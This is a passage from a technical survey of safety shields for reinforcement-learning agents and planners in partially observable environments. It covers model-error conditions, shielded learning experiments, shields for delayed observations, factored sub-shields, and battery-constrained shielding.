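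The published paper's formal definition states this condition correctly, but the sentence introducing the avoid theorem reverses it, requiring every transition in the model to exist in the real environment. A model that left out every dangerous outcome could satisfy the reversed condition.

Extra transitions in the model do not compromise safety because they can only enlarge the estimated support. The support still contains the true state, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe from every state in the support. But if the model wrongly includes a second exit from a room, a reach-avoid shield may let the agent enter and lock the real exit behind it. The agent would then be safe but unable to reach the goal.

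A missing transition can cause harm even if the transition itself is harmless. Suppose the floor at L is slippery, and a robot that stays there slides to R once in a hundred times. One model leaves out the slide and another includes it:

| Event | Support without the slide | Support with the slide |
|---|---|---|
| The robot looks and observes L | {L⁺} | {L⁺} |
| The robot stays | {L} | {L, R} |
| Actions now allowed | right, stay, look | stay, look |

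When the model omits the slide, the shield lets the robot move right, and the robot falls if it has slid to R. The model describes the effects of moving left and right correctly, but the shield fails because the estimator has dropped the true state from the support. If the robot looked again and observed R, the new support would be empty, which would reveal the error, but the robot is not required to look before it moves.

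Both theorems cover only changes to the transitions and assume that the model's states and observations are correct. An observation missing from the model could therefore make the estimator drop the true state in the same way.

Carr and colleagues argue that engineers of safety-critical systems often know which transitions are possible even if they can only estimate the probabilities. Later work on fully observable systems makes similar assumptions. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt (2026) assumes that the graph of possible transitions is known and learns the probabilities while the agent explores. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes how to learn the graph from a simulator, given a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. If that bound is 0.01, for example, 1,000 independent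 trials of an action in a state have at most about a 4 in 100,000 chance of missing a given transition. Such trials require a simulator that reveals its state.

### Six domains and five learning algorithms

Carr and colleagues used six of the grid worlds on which Junges and colleagues had tested their algorithm, one each from Rocks, Refuel, Evade, Avoid, Intercept and Obstacle. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps, or 350 in Evade. Most rewards were sparse, so the agent received little useful feedback before it reached a goal or came to harm.

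The experiments covered five algorithms. DQN and DDQN estimate the return of each action, while REINFORCE, PPO and discrete SAC adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The SAC network had a memory for past inputs. REINFORCE trained for 5,000 episodes and the others for 100,000 steps.

For REINFORCE, they counted the episodes in which the agent violated the specification, averaged over the six domains:

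| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

An episode can contain at most one violation, so the unshielded agent violated the specification in 63% of its training episodes. The shielded agent had no violations, as the theorems predict when the model is correct. The simulator and the shield used the same models, so the experiment confirms that the software works but doesn't test what happens if a designer models a transition incorrectly.

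The shield also made learning faster. In Obstacle, the reward is −1 for each move, −1,000 for hitting a trap, and 1,000 for reaching the exit. An unshielded agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps on average, and about 95% of its episodes end with a large negative reward. A shielded agent that moves at random can't crash, and reaches the exit after about 47 steps on average. A new learner behaves much like a random agent, so with a shield it soon discovers the reward for reaching the exit.

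A reach-avoid shield also keeps the learner out of dead ends, which are harmless states from which it cannot reach the goal. Carr and colleagues illustrate this with an environment with three regions. The first is a dead end, the second always leads to the goal, and the third carries a small risk of harm. A learner that chooses at random enters the second region in only a third of its episodes. It may prefer the third for a long time if harm there is rare or the reward arrives sooner.

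Without a shield, the learner may also end up doing nothing. In Avoid, where each step carries a penalty of 1, it learned to stay in a corner that the patrols never reach, for a total reward of −100. The best possible total was 991.

Hidden information accounted for much of the difficulty. When Carr and colleagues made the state visible, even unshielded REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six domains. They also rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal, which helped at first but sometimes led to a worse final policy and seemed to encourage unshielded agents to take risks. In Intercept, the shield helped every algorithm they compared, but DQN and DDQN still struggled to find the best policy.

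### Why knowing the support is not enough

A state estimator is simpler to provide than a shield because it requires no winning region. It also helped the agents learn. In Obstacle, shielded REINFORCE agents that received only the observations needed about 2,000 episodes to learn good estimates of future rewards, while those that also received the support computed by the estimator learned them quickly.

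But an estimator only summarizes the past, while a shield also takes into account what can happen next. Unshielded agents made unsafe choices even when they knew the support. In one Obstacle episode, the agent could be in either of two columns of the grid. Moving south was a good choice in the first column but led towards a trap in the second. DQN estimated the following returns:

| Possible positions | West | South | North | East |
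|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either column | 733 | 784 | 606 | 687 |
| Second column only | 499 | −456 | −417 | 404 |

The agent rated south as the worst choice when it knew that it was in the second column, but as the best when it could be in either column. It moved south twice and hit the trap. A learner that maximizes expected return may accept such a risk if the likely gain is large enough. The shield would have blocked the move because it was unsafe from one of the agent's possible positions.

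Carr and colleagues also gave an unshielded learner the observation, the belief support and the list of actions that the shield would have allowed. It still did much worse in Obstacle than a shielded learner that received only the observation. The unshielded learner had to learn to follow the list, whereas the shield enforced it from the first episode.

### Removing the shield after training

A designer may want to remove the shield once the agent has learned enough. The shield may be too restrictive for a task where occasional violations are acceptable. Removing it also makes the trained network easier to verify, because the analysis no longer has to include the shield.

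Carr and colleagues trained REINFORCE agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes. They then either switched it off abruptly or applied it at each step with a probability that gradually fell from one to zero. The 1,867 violations after sudden removal therefore occurred in the remaining 4,000 episodes, a rate of 47%. The agents had learned some good behaviour while training with the shield, but they still had to learn to avoid actions that the shield had always blocked.

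Agents whose shield was gradually removed committed only 27 violations, in less than 1% of the remaining episodes. The count was low partly because the shield was still blocking many unsafe actions. After learning, these agents committed five violations, compared with 1,023 for unshielded agents. This later result is better evidence of what the agents had learned, provided that the shield was completely off by then.

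Carr and colleagues write in their abstract that the agents "remain safe" after initial training with a shield. The five remaining violations contradict this, and they acknowledge in the main text that gradually removing the shield does not prevent all violations. The method also teaches the agent by occasionally letting it take unsafe actions, so it is unsuitable for a task in which a single accident is unacceptable. None of the theorems apply once the shield starts letting such actions through.

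### Limits and later evidence

Shielding sometimes had little effect on performance. In Evade, a random agent reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. The shield often did not restrict the agent's choices, and many of the collisions it prevented were very unlikely. When it blocked a move, the agent could often take an equally good one or scan the grid.

With very short episodes, the shield could make performance worse. In Refuel, the rover's movements are uncertain, so it sometimes needs several attempts to reach the goal, and the shield sends it back to refuel whenever it might run out of fuel. When episodes lasted 13 steps, the shielded rover never reached the goal, while an unshielded rover often did by risking running out of fuel. The unshielded rover's advantage disappeared in longer episodes.

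When comparing learning speeds, Carr and colleagues mostly used the default settings of their learning software and did not tune each algorithm for each domain. They varied the network size and learning rate only in Refuel and Obstacle. Better settings might have narrowed the gap between shielded and unshielded agents, but would not have given the unshielded agents any guarantee.

In their 2025 follow-up, Carr and colleagues report the same 3,153 and 1,023 violations without a shield, and none with one. They describe only four domains, so these figures appear to come from the original study rather than a replication. They also report that unshielded agents succeeded in 25% of runs during learning and 40% afterwards, compared with 90% and 95% for shielded agents. The time needed to compute a shield grew quickly with the number of states. The shield for an Obstacle grid with 257 states took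 6,314 seconds, and the one for a grid with 401 states was not ready after 100,000 seconds.

Other groups have tested the approach. Scarbro and Mangal confirm that the shield is safe but find that it can be too restrictive to use. Without a shield, the planner in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* sometimes entered unsafe states. Shields built from the same kind of winning region prevented this with little effect on planning time.

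That planner represents its belief with a random sample of states, which may leave out an unlikely but dangerous one. If the true state has a probability of 0.001, a sample of 1,000 independent draws misses it 37% of the time. A shield that checks only the sampled states may then allow an unsafe action, even if its winning region and model are correct. Carr and colleagues' estimator avoids this problem by tracking every possible state.

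## 2004 to 2023: shields for observations that arrive late

The shields described so far receive each observation immediately. In a car, software has to process each camera image, and a message from another vehicle may have to wait for a free radio channel. By the time the information reaches the shield, the state has usually changed.

Such a delay is a special kind of partial observability. The shield receives every state exactly, but d steps late, where a step is one action and the environment's response. At any time, it has only the last state it received and the d actions chosen since. From these it can compute the forward set, which contains every state the environment could be in now. It applies the d actions in order, starting from the last received state, and includes every possible response of the environment at each step. The forward set is the belief support here, so an action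 is safe only if it is safe from every state in the set.

### A car and a pedestrian

Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, introduce the problem through the example of a car that detects a pedestrian and knows how old the detection is. Suppose that a step lasts half a second, that the car covers 5 m per step and needs three steps and 12 m to stop, and that the pedestrian can walk up to 1 m per step in either direction. If the car brakes now, the gap shrinks by at most 12 + 3 = 15 m. If it drives on for one more step and then brakes, the gap shrinks by at most 5 + 12 + 4 = 21 m. If the detection is not delayed, the shield therefore lets the car drive on when the gap is larger than 21 m.

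Now suppose that readings arrive two steps late. The latest one shows a gap of 34 m, and the car has driven on in both steps since. The shield can subtract the 10 m that the car has covered, but the pedestrian may have walked up to 2 m towards the car or away from it. The gap is now between 22 and 26 m, so driving on is still safe. If the reading had been 32 m, the gap would be between 20 and 24 m, and the shield would make the car brake, even if the pedestrian had walked away and the true gap was 24 m. Each further step of delay widens the range by 2 m.

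### Turning delay into a larger game

The car can always fall back on braking. Other agents have no action that is safe everywhere, so their shields have to plan further ahead. *What's to Come is Still Unsure?* (Chen, Fränzle and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three safe states:

| State | Safe action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 2 |
| 1 | b | 3 |
| 2 | a | 1 or 3 |
| 3 | b | 1 or 2 |

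Any other action leads to a bad state. With a delay of one step, if the last observed state is 2, the agent is now in 1 or 3, where b is safe. If the last observed state is 3, the agent is now in 1 or 2, where a is safe. If it is 1, the safe action depends on what the agent did there. After a, the agent is in 2 and must choose a again, and after b, it is in 3 and must choose b again. The shield therefore has to store that action as well as the last observed state.

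This suggests a way to remove the delay from the game. Each state of the new game is a pair (s; a₁, …, a_d), where s is the last known state and a₁, …, a_d are the actions whose effects the shield has not yet seen. When the agent adds an action a, the game applies a₁ to s, the environment chooses a response s′, and the new pair is

(s′; a₂, …, a_d, a)

The same game also describes an agent that sees the state immediately but whose actions wait in a queue for d steps. The agent must first fill the queue without having seen anything. After that, the new game has full information, and the usual backward computation solves it.

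The drawback is that the number of possible queues grows exponentially with the delay. With |A| actions and a delay of d steps, the new game has up to |A|ᵈ copies of every original state, or up to 15,625 for five actions and a delay of six steps. In *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure* (2020), the extended version of their work, Chen and colleagues credit Tripakis with observing this exponential growth. *Decentralized control of discrete-event systems with bounded or unbounded delay communication* (Tripakis, 2004) studies controllers that exchange messages while the system they control keeps running. In one model, at most k events can occur between sending and receiving a message.

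A fixed delay is still much easier to handle than general partial observability. Every reading identifies a past state exactly, so the shield never has to account for more than d steps of uncertainty. If the sensor is noisy as well as late, the designer needs the general subset construction.

### Solving for one delay after another

Chen and colleagues' algorithm first computes the most permissive safe policy for a delay of zero steps, then uses it to compute the policy for a delay of one step, and so on. This avoids building the whole game at once.

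To go from delay k to k + 1, the algorithm considers each last known state s and each queue. It applies the oldest action in the queue to s and finds all possible next states. For each of them, it looks up the actions that the policy for delay k allows with the rest of the queue. The new policy allows only the actions that appear in all of these sets. In the three-state example, this gives:

| Last known state | Queue | Possible present states | Allowed action |
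|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 2 | a |
| 1 | b | 3 | b |
| 2 | a | 1 or 3 | b |
| 3 | b | 1 or 2 | a |

Suppose the delay is two steps, the last known state is 2, and the queue contains actions a and b. After a, the agent was in state 1 or 3. After b, it may be in any of the three states. No action is safe in both 2 and 3, so the set of allowed actions is empty.

The algorithm then works backwards and forbids every action that could lead to this situation. For example, if the last known state is 1 and the queue contains a twice, the only candidate for the next action is b. But b would lead to state 2 with the queue a, b, so the algorithm removes it, leaving no allowed action here either. Eventually no actions remain, which proves that no shield can handle a delay of two steps in this game.

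After each round, the algorithm discards every state from which the agent can no longer stay safe. This is sound because an agent that can stay safe under a longer delay can also do so under a shorter one, by holding back each reading until it is as old as the longer delay. So if the agent cannot stay safe from a state at delay k, it cannot do so at any longer delay. The policy at each stage also has to be the most permissive one, because an action it left out might be the only one that works at the next delay.

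In the worst case, the algorithm takes as long as solving the large game directly, but in practice discarding lost states saves a lot of work. Chen and colleagues tested it on a robot that must avoid a child in a room with obstacles. They count the robot's move and the child's move separately, so two of their time units equal one step here. In a 7 × 7 room with a delay of one step, the direct method took 2,183 seconds and the incremental one took 19, using the same basic solver.

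They also compared it with SafetySynth, which had won its track of an international synthesis competition from 2016 to 2018. For this test, the child could move only left or down. SafetySynth used decision diagrams to solve the large game, and it was faster for short delays:

| Delay in a 7 × 7 room | SafetySynth | Incremental algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 s | 3.6 s |
| One step | 2.5 s | 10 s |
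| Two steps | 23 s | 31 s |
| Three steps (no safe policy exists) | 2,225 s | 33 s |

### How much delay an agent can tolerate

Some agents can tolerate any delay, such as a parked car that can stay parked. *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues, 2023) shows that deciding whether an agent can stay safe under every possible delay is PSPACE-complete, and that the same question for reaching a goal is EXPTIME-complete. The paper also proves a conjecture from the earlier work that every safety game has a critical delay, at most exponential in the size of the game. An agent that can cope with this delay can cope with any longer one, so an algorithm that tries one delay after another can stop at the critical delay.

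If no shield exists for a given delay, the agent may still avoid harm by luck. Chen and colleagues describe a game in which the agent has to repeat the "heads" or "tails" that its opponent just showed. With any delay, the agent has to guess, so no policy is certain to succeed, but the opponent has no certain way to win either because the agent might always guess correctly. Fränzle and colleagues show that for every rational number between 0 and 1, there is a game under delay that the agent's best policy wins with exactly that probability. Their result covers objectives more general than safety.

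### Choosing a replacement action

Cano Córdoba and colleagues turned these policies into post-posed shields, which replace an unsafe action with a safe one. To check the agent's choice, the shield looks up the last known state and the queue of pending actions.

Several safe replacements may be available, and a poor choice may force the shield to intervene again soon. Cano Córdoba and colleagues propose two scores for a state. Its controllability is the longest delay, up to a chosen maximum, under which the agent can stay safe starting from that state. Its robustness is the length of the shortest path to an unsafe state. Since the shield cannot observe the present state, it picks the action with the best average score over the forward set.

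Controllability and robustness can rank actions differently. In an example from *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a robot moves on a grid with two forbidden cells, and the environment may push it by one cell after each move. In the shield's latest observation, the robot is directly to the left of a forbidden cell, with a move up pending, and the shield now allows only up or left. Left has the higher average controllability, 2.85 against 2.81, but up scores better on robustness.

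Cano Córdoba proves that the robustness and controllability scores can differ by any amount. For example, a robot working next to a machine with a fixed, known cycle may always be one wrong move from harm, so its robustness is low. But it can calculate the machine's current state however old its last reading is, so its controllability is unlimited. Conversely, a state may be many steps from harm and still be uncontrollable if the environment can steer the agent into a situation where a late reading is useless.

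Robustness takes less computation than controllability, because it needs only a single search through the states, while controllability requires solving the game for every delay up to the chosen maximum. The 2023 paper puts the worst-case computation for solving the game at order |S|ᵈ, where |S| is the number of states and d is the delay. The 2025 thesis gives a much lower bound, in which only the number of actions is raised to the power of the delay. With three actions and a delay of three steps, that factor is 3³ = 27.

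A shield can save more time by storing only the last m actions in the queue, which reduces the factor from |A|ᵈ to |A|ᵐ, but it then has to keep the agent further from danger. Cano Córdoba proves that the agent can stay safe only from states with a robustness of at least d − m + 1. With a delay of three steps (d = 3) and one stored action (m = 1), the minimum robustness is three steps.

### Driving in a simulator

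Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. They made its standard driver program more reckless. The shield's model used steps of 0.5 seconds, and the car could accelerate, brake or coast. To allow for the difference between this coarse model and the simulator's continuous motion, they overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking power.

In one scenario, the car approaches an intersection at the same time as another car, and the shield receives the other car's position and speed after a delay. The model represents each car's distance from the crossing in steps of 2 m, up to 100 m, and its speed in steps of 1 m/s, up to 20 m/s. This gives about 1.1 million combinations.

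In the other scenario, pedestrians are near a crosswalk and can move 1 m per step in any direction. A state is unsafe if the car is going faster than 2 m/s within 5 m of a pedestrian who is closer to the crosswalk than the car is. This rule allows contact at walking pace.

| Delay | Time to compute the intersection shield | Time to compute the pedestrian shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |
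| 0.5 s | 13 s | 9 s |
| 1 s | 48 s | 34 s |
| 1.5 s | 167 s | 119 s |

Each step of delay after the first multiplied the time needed to compute a shield by about 3.5 to 4. If that growth continued, a pedestrian shield for a 3-second delay would take well over an hour to compute, but a designer needs to compute it only once.

Longer delays made the shields brake earlier. At the intersection, with no delay, the shield braked continuously until the danger had passed. With longer delays, the shields often switched on and off several times during one approach, because they braked for the worst the other car could have done and released the brake when a later reading showed it had not happened. The car avoided a collision in every intersection scenario tested.

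In the pedestrian scenario, the shield occasionally had no action it could allow. This cannot happen if the model is correct, so the simulator must have reached a situation that was impossible in the model. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to rounding positions and speeds to the model's coarse values. The agent never violated the safety rule, but the proof of safety does not cover these moments. The thesis acknowledges that the shield's behaviour is undefined when reality differs from the model, and suggests a finer model as a remedy.

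### The price of delay on a grid

A second experiment measured how delay affects performance. A robot collected treasures on a grid with dead ends while a child chased it. The child moved one cell at a time, while the robot could move two cells in a line or three in an L shape. The figures are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps each. The figures for the preemptive shield, which gives the robot a list of safe actions to choose from, come from the thesis.

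| Result | Shield | No delay | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures | Preemptive | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Treasures | Replacement by robustness | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Treasures | Replacement by controllability | 41.3 | 33.9 | 31.8 | 27.5 |
| Interventions | Preemptive | 117.4 | 150.4 | 160.1 | 182.2 |
| Interventions | Replacement by robustness | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
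| Interventions | Replacement by controllability | 85.0 | 95.9 | 106.9 | 122.7 |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected 33% to 40% fewer treasures than without delay. Much of that loss already appeared at a delay of one step, especially with the preemptive shield. The two replacement rules performed similarly because they usually picked the same action, so the robustness score, which takes less computation, seems sufficient here. At every delay, the preemptive shield intervened more often but let the robot collect more treasures.

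Neither the driver program nor the robot was learning during these tests, so the experiments show how delay affects a shield's restrictions but not how it affects training.

### Varying delays and lost messages

Message delays in real networks are rarely constant. If the delay varies but never exceeds d steps, a shield for a constant delay of d still works, provided that each message has a timestamp and the shield stores early messages until they are d steps old. This also puts out-of-order messages back in sequence. Chen and colleagues prove that a safe policy exists for varying delays of up to d steps exactly when one exists for a constant delay of d.

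Waiting leaves fresh information unused, so when a recent reading is available, a shield may instead switch to the policy for a shorter delay, which is more permissive. It must then avoid states that are safe only if the next reading is also recent. Suppose a drone can fly through a narrow tunnel only with up-to-date readings. If the next reading might be late, the shield must keep the drone out of the tunnel, even if the current reading is fresh.

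The same method handles lost messages. If up to k messages in a row may be lost and the rest arrive immediately, the latest reading is never more than k steps old. Whenever a reading arrives, the shield plans actions for the next k steps, and it uses them if no newer reading follows. Delays in carrying out actions require no new theory because only the total delay matters, so a sensor delay of two steps and an actuator delay of one are equivalent to a sensor delay of three. If commands to the actuator can be lost, the shield can send the planned actions for the next k steps each time, and the actuator stores them.

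All of these guarantees need a firm upper limit on the delay. If a network loses each message independently with probability 0.1, no such limit exists. At two messages per second, four losses in a row occur after about an hour and a half on average, and a shield built for at most three would then have no guarantee.

*You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) extends the theory of delayed control from fixed time steps to games in continuous time. The recent solver by Pan and colleagues for games with infinitely many states constructs its own memory and can also use late information. In one example, after a delayed observation indicates a loss, the controller treats a number it stored earlier as an upper bound.

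## 2023 to 2025: splitting large problems and limiting memory

The exact shields described so far need a winning region for the whole model, which takes too long to compute when the model is large. Later methods all involve tradeoffs. Some keep the zero-risk guarantee on larger models by splitting the model into parts or removing the battery level from the state, while others limit what the controller can remember.

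### Shielding a planner that simulates

In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng split the model for an agent that plans online, meaning that it works out each action just before taking it. The planner is Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning (POMCP), which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010. POMCP represents the belief by a sample of states. To choose an action, it runs thousands of simulations, each from a state in this sample, and stores the results in a tree of histories. After a simulated history h, it picks the action a with the highest value of

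V(ha) + c · √(log N(h) / N(ha))

Here V(ha) is the average return of earlier simulations that took a after h, and N counts how often simulations have reached a history. V favours actions that have done well, the square root favours actions the planner has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the balance between the two. When a simulation leaves the tree, it continues with random actions. Finally, the agent takes the action with the best average, and the simulated states that fit the real observation become the next sample.

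The simplest way to add a shield is to check all actions before the simulations start and remove the unsafe ones. Suppose a robot moves one cell with probability 0.8 and slides two cells with probability 0.2, and its sample contains the second and third cells of a row. Moving east could take it to the third, fourth or fifth cell. The fifth contains an obstacle, so the shield removes the move east.

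Pruning affects only the next real action. Later in a simulation, the robot can still drive through an obstacle, for a penalty of 5, to reach a flag with a reward of 1,000. The planner may choose an action because of a shortcut that the shield will block when the robot gets there. Backtracking also applies the check inside the simulations. Whenever a simulation reaches a new state, the planner adds it to the states already found for that simulated history. If the enlarged set is outside the winning region, the planner cuts off the action that led there, so the averages come to reflect paths that the shielded robot could follow.

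Both checks use sampled states, so neither is exact. Sheng and colleagues call pruning safe if the sample is large enough, but they describe backtracking as safe without this condition. Backtracking can also miss a rare bad outcome, because it blocks an action only after a simulation has reached that outcome.

### Winning regions room by room

Sheng and colleagues divide a large grid into rooms to find its winning region. Each room's model contains the room's cells and its outlets, which are the cells outside the room that the robot can reach from it in one move. In a 6 × 6 grid with four rooms, the top-left room has nine cells and four outlets. In the room's model, a robot that enters an outlet stays there.

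The algorithm first computes the winning region of the room with the flag. Outlets of neighbouring rooms that lie in this region become goals for those neighbouring rooms. The algorithm then computes the neighbours' winning regions, sets goals for their neighbours in the same way, and continues until no room's goals change. The shield allows an action if every support that can follow it lies in some room's winning region.

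Sheng and colleagues prove that the regions together are productive, because a path through one room ends where a path through the next begins. Their proof requires the robot's support to be winning as a whole when it enters the next room, which is a stronger condition than each possible cell being winning by itself.

Working room by room can miss winning supports. In an example from the paper, the border between two rooms runs between the third and fourth cells of a row. From the fourth cell, moving east or south may end in an obstacle. From the fifth, the robot can safely reach the flag. A robot in the fourth cell can therefore go back west to the third and try east again, until it slides straight to the fifth. This almost surely works, but the algorithm cannot find it, because the third and fourth cells are in different rooms and it can add each only after the other.

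The experiments used versions of three grid worlds from earlier studies. The second number in a name is the battery capacity in Refuel and the number of rocks in Rocks. All figures are averages over ten runs, with 40,000 simulations per step.

| Instance | States | Unsafe states entered without a shield | Return without a shield | Whole region, backtracking | Factored regions, pruning | Factored regions, backtracking |
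|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle(9) | 82 | 1.9 | 974 | 962 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuel(6,8) | 272 | 20.4 | 861 | 940 | 913 | 918 |
| Refuel(9,6) | 470 | 40.0 | 742 | 905 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuel(12,8) | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199 | time-out | −248 | 934 |
| Rocks(6,3) | 4,157 | 0.7 | 1,001 | 1,021 | 841 | 1,062 |
| Rocks(8,4) | 37,000 | 0.5 | 1,013 | time-out | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocks(9,6) | 1,200,000 | 1.9 | 1,008 | time-out | −119 | 540 |

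No shielded run entered an unsafe state. The whole region took more than an hour to compute for three models, while the factored computation finished on all of them. Backtracking achieved a higher return than pruning in all 15 comparisons, which include two smaller Obstacle grids and the whole-region shields. Among models where both kinds of region were available, factoring clearly reduced the return of backtracking only in Refuel(9,6), although ten runs are too few to detect small differences. In Rocks(9,6), even the better shielded planner achieved only about half the return of the unshielded one.

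### Sub-shields and their joints

Carr and colleagues brought this idea to reinforcement learning in 2025. They also extend each part of the model by the states one move beyond its border, but they do not merge the winning regions. Each part has its own sub-shield, and the agent may take an action only if all the relevant sub-shields allow it. For example, if the agent could be in either of two quadrants of a grid, each quadrant's sub-shield receives the possible states in that quadrant and returns a list of allowed actions. The agent then chooses an action that appears on both lists.

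This limits the size of the supports each sub-shield has to handle. A quadrant of the 8 × 8 Obstacle grid has 37 states including its border, so it has at most 2³⁷ supports, or about 1.4 · 10¹¹. The whole grid has 65 states, so the same bound is 2⁶⁵, or about 3.7 · 10¹⁹.

The combined shield is safe if the parts fit together properly:

- Every state belongs to the interior of at least one part.
- Each part's model starts from at least those initial states that lie inside it.
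- Each part includes all states one move beyond its border, and bad states there still count as bad.
- The supports of the parts together contain every state the agent could be in.

To meet the last condition, a program can track the support in the whole model and give each sub-shield the portion that falls in its part. This is much easier than computing a winning region. Carr and colleagues prove by induction that no allowed action leads to a bad state. Wherever the agent is, some part contains its current state and all possible next states, and that part's sub-shield blocks any action that could lead to a bad state.

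The theorem does not guarantee that the agent always has an allowed action. Suppose a designer puts the robot's dark positions L and R into different parts, and the robot can neither look nor stay. The sub-shield that receives only L allows only right, and the one that receives only R allows only left, so they have no allowed action in common. In the part with the room above, L and R are harmless endpoints, so its sub-shield allows the hatch. The robot never falls, but it gets stuck, just as it did with the cautious patch to the visible-state table.

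For reach-avoid specifications, Carr and colleagues turn border states into goals if they lead towards a part with a real goal. They also compute each sub-shield for an initial support enlarged to include all the states where the agent could enter. If this support is winning, the agent can safely start from any of those states. But the enlarged support may be losing even if the agent would never be that uncertain on arrival. Carr and colleagues do not prove a theorem about reaching the goal, and the case of a support spread across two parts remains open.

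They divided the Obstacle and Refuel grids into quadrants. For Evade and Intercept, they used 16 parts, one for each combination of the agent's quadrant and its opponent's. The table compares the largest model for which they could compute a single shield with the largest model of known size for which they could compute sub-shields:

| Domain | Single shield: states | Time | Sub-shields: states in the whole model | States per part | Time |
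|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 257 | 6,314 s | 401 | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel | 1,201 | 816 s | 4,609 | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Evade | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 16,391 | 7,121 | 1,609 s |
| Intercept | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 49,235 | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

The models in the right half are between 1.6 and 5.1 times as large as those on the left. This gain is useful but far below the "two orders of magnitude" in the abstract. Sub-shields also worked for a larger Evade grid, but Carr and colleagues do not give its total size. On models that both methods could handle, sub-shields took as little as one eleventh of the time, but 2 seconds instead of 1 on the smallest Obstacle grid.

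Agents with sub-shields never violated the specification. During learning, 75% of their runs succeeded, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield, and afterwards both groups reached 95%. Splitting the model also let the designers start training episodes in any part, which reduced convergence time from about 3,500 episodes to 2,000. Carr and colleagues chose all the divisions by hand. They suggest that graph-partitioning algorithms could find weakly connected parts automatically, but a model in which every state leads to many others has no such parts.

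### A battery the agent can read

Including a battery's charge level in the state can make a model large even if the environment is small. A battery with 100 units multiplies the number of states by 101, and the number of possible supports can grow by a much larger factor. *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2023) keeps the charge level out of the state.

They can do this because the robot can read its charge from its battery gauge even when it doesn't know where it is, so the support only has to record possible positions. More charge never makes an action less safe, so the shield keeps a table with the lowest charge at which each action is allowed for each support. The size of this table doesn't depend on the battery's capacity. If the gauge may be off by a known amount, the robot can subtract that amount from the reading.

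If an action uses 2 units of energy and the supports that could follow it require up to 4, the threshold is 6. At a charging station, the threshold is 0 as long as a full battery holds at least 6 units.

The robot must also reach its goal almost surely, so the problem of the two lifts that look alike, one working and one broken, arises again. Ajdarów and colleagues work with pairs made up of a support and a token that marks one state in the support as the supposed true state. An earlier algorithm by Blahoudek and colleagues computes thresholds in polynomial time for models with visible states. However, if it is applied directly to the pairs, it can choose a different action for each position of the token, as if the robot knew which lift worked.

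Ajdarów and colleagues correct this by removing charging stations from the model. Suppose there is a charger beside each lift, so that a robot at the broken one can wait forever without running out of power. The algorithm finds that the pair with its token on the broken lift has no path to the goal, and removes the charger from all pairs with that support, including the pair with its token on the working lift. Waiting uses energy, so a robot that had to wait long enough would now run out of power, however much charge it had when it went there. No charge level is therefore high enough for the robot to go there. The algorithm recomputes the thresholds and removes further chargers until nothing changes.

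The resulting shield is exact, meaning that it blocks every action that could exhaust the battery or lead to a trap and allows every policy that safely reaches the goal with probability one. The method applies only if the robot can read its charge and recognize charging stations, the stations always fill the battery completely, and the robot cannot idle indefinitely without using energy. Computing the shield still takes exponential time in the number of states.

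The experiments combined this shield with POMCP. The planner sampled its belief but also stored the exact support for each simulated history, so the shield accounted for even unlikely states. In the Tiger problem, an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors, and listening uses energy. The underwater vehicle drifts with the current and has a noisy position sensor. The electric car drives through Manhattan without knowing whether traffic is light, medium or heavy. Each percentage comes from 100 runs, or 1,000 for Tiger.

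| Problem | States | Time to compute shield | Never ran out, with and without shield | Reached goal, with and without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, hearing 85% accurate | 8 | under 1 s | 100%, 99.9% | 99.5%, 99.4% |
| Tiger, hearing 60% accurate | 8 | under 1 s | 100%, 86.8% | 57.3%, 48.5% |
| Underwater, 8 × 8 | 64 | 11 s | 100%, 61% | 98%, 60% |
| Underwater, 12 × 12 | 144 | 77 s | 100%, 8% | 92%, 7% |
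| Underwater, 16 × 16 | 256 | 215 s | 100%, 4% | 87%, 3% |
| Underwater, 20 × 20 | 400 | 494 s | 100%, 6% | 87%, 5% |
| Manhattan | 22,434 | 65 s | 100%, 99% | 50%, 56% |

The shield for Manhattan took less time than the one for the largest underwater grid, although its model has 56 times as many states. The Manhattan model has exactly three states per observation, which matches the three traffic levels, so only a few supports can occur. The underwater vehicle's reading may come from its true cell or any adjacent one, which leaves up to five possible positions.

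In Manhattan, the unshielded car reached its goal slightly more often than the shielded one (56% of runs against 50%) but ran out of power once. Ajdarów and colleagues explain that it takes a faster route with a small risk. With only 100 runs each, the difference could also be due to chance.

### What a limited memory must keep track of

A shield for a single part of a model may still need exponentially many supports. A designer can instead fix the number of memory states in advance and copy every POMDP state once for each of them, as in the SAT-based search for a single policy. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, define the result as a product of the POMDP and a memory with k nodes. In a state ⟨s, n⟩, where n is the memory node, the action ⟨a, m⟩ takes action a and switches the memory to m:

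P(⟨s, n⟩, ⟨a, m⟩, ⟨s′, m⟩) = T(s, a, s′)

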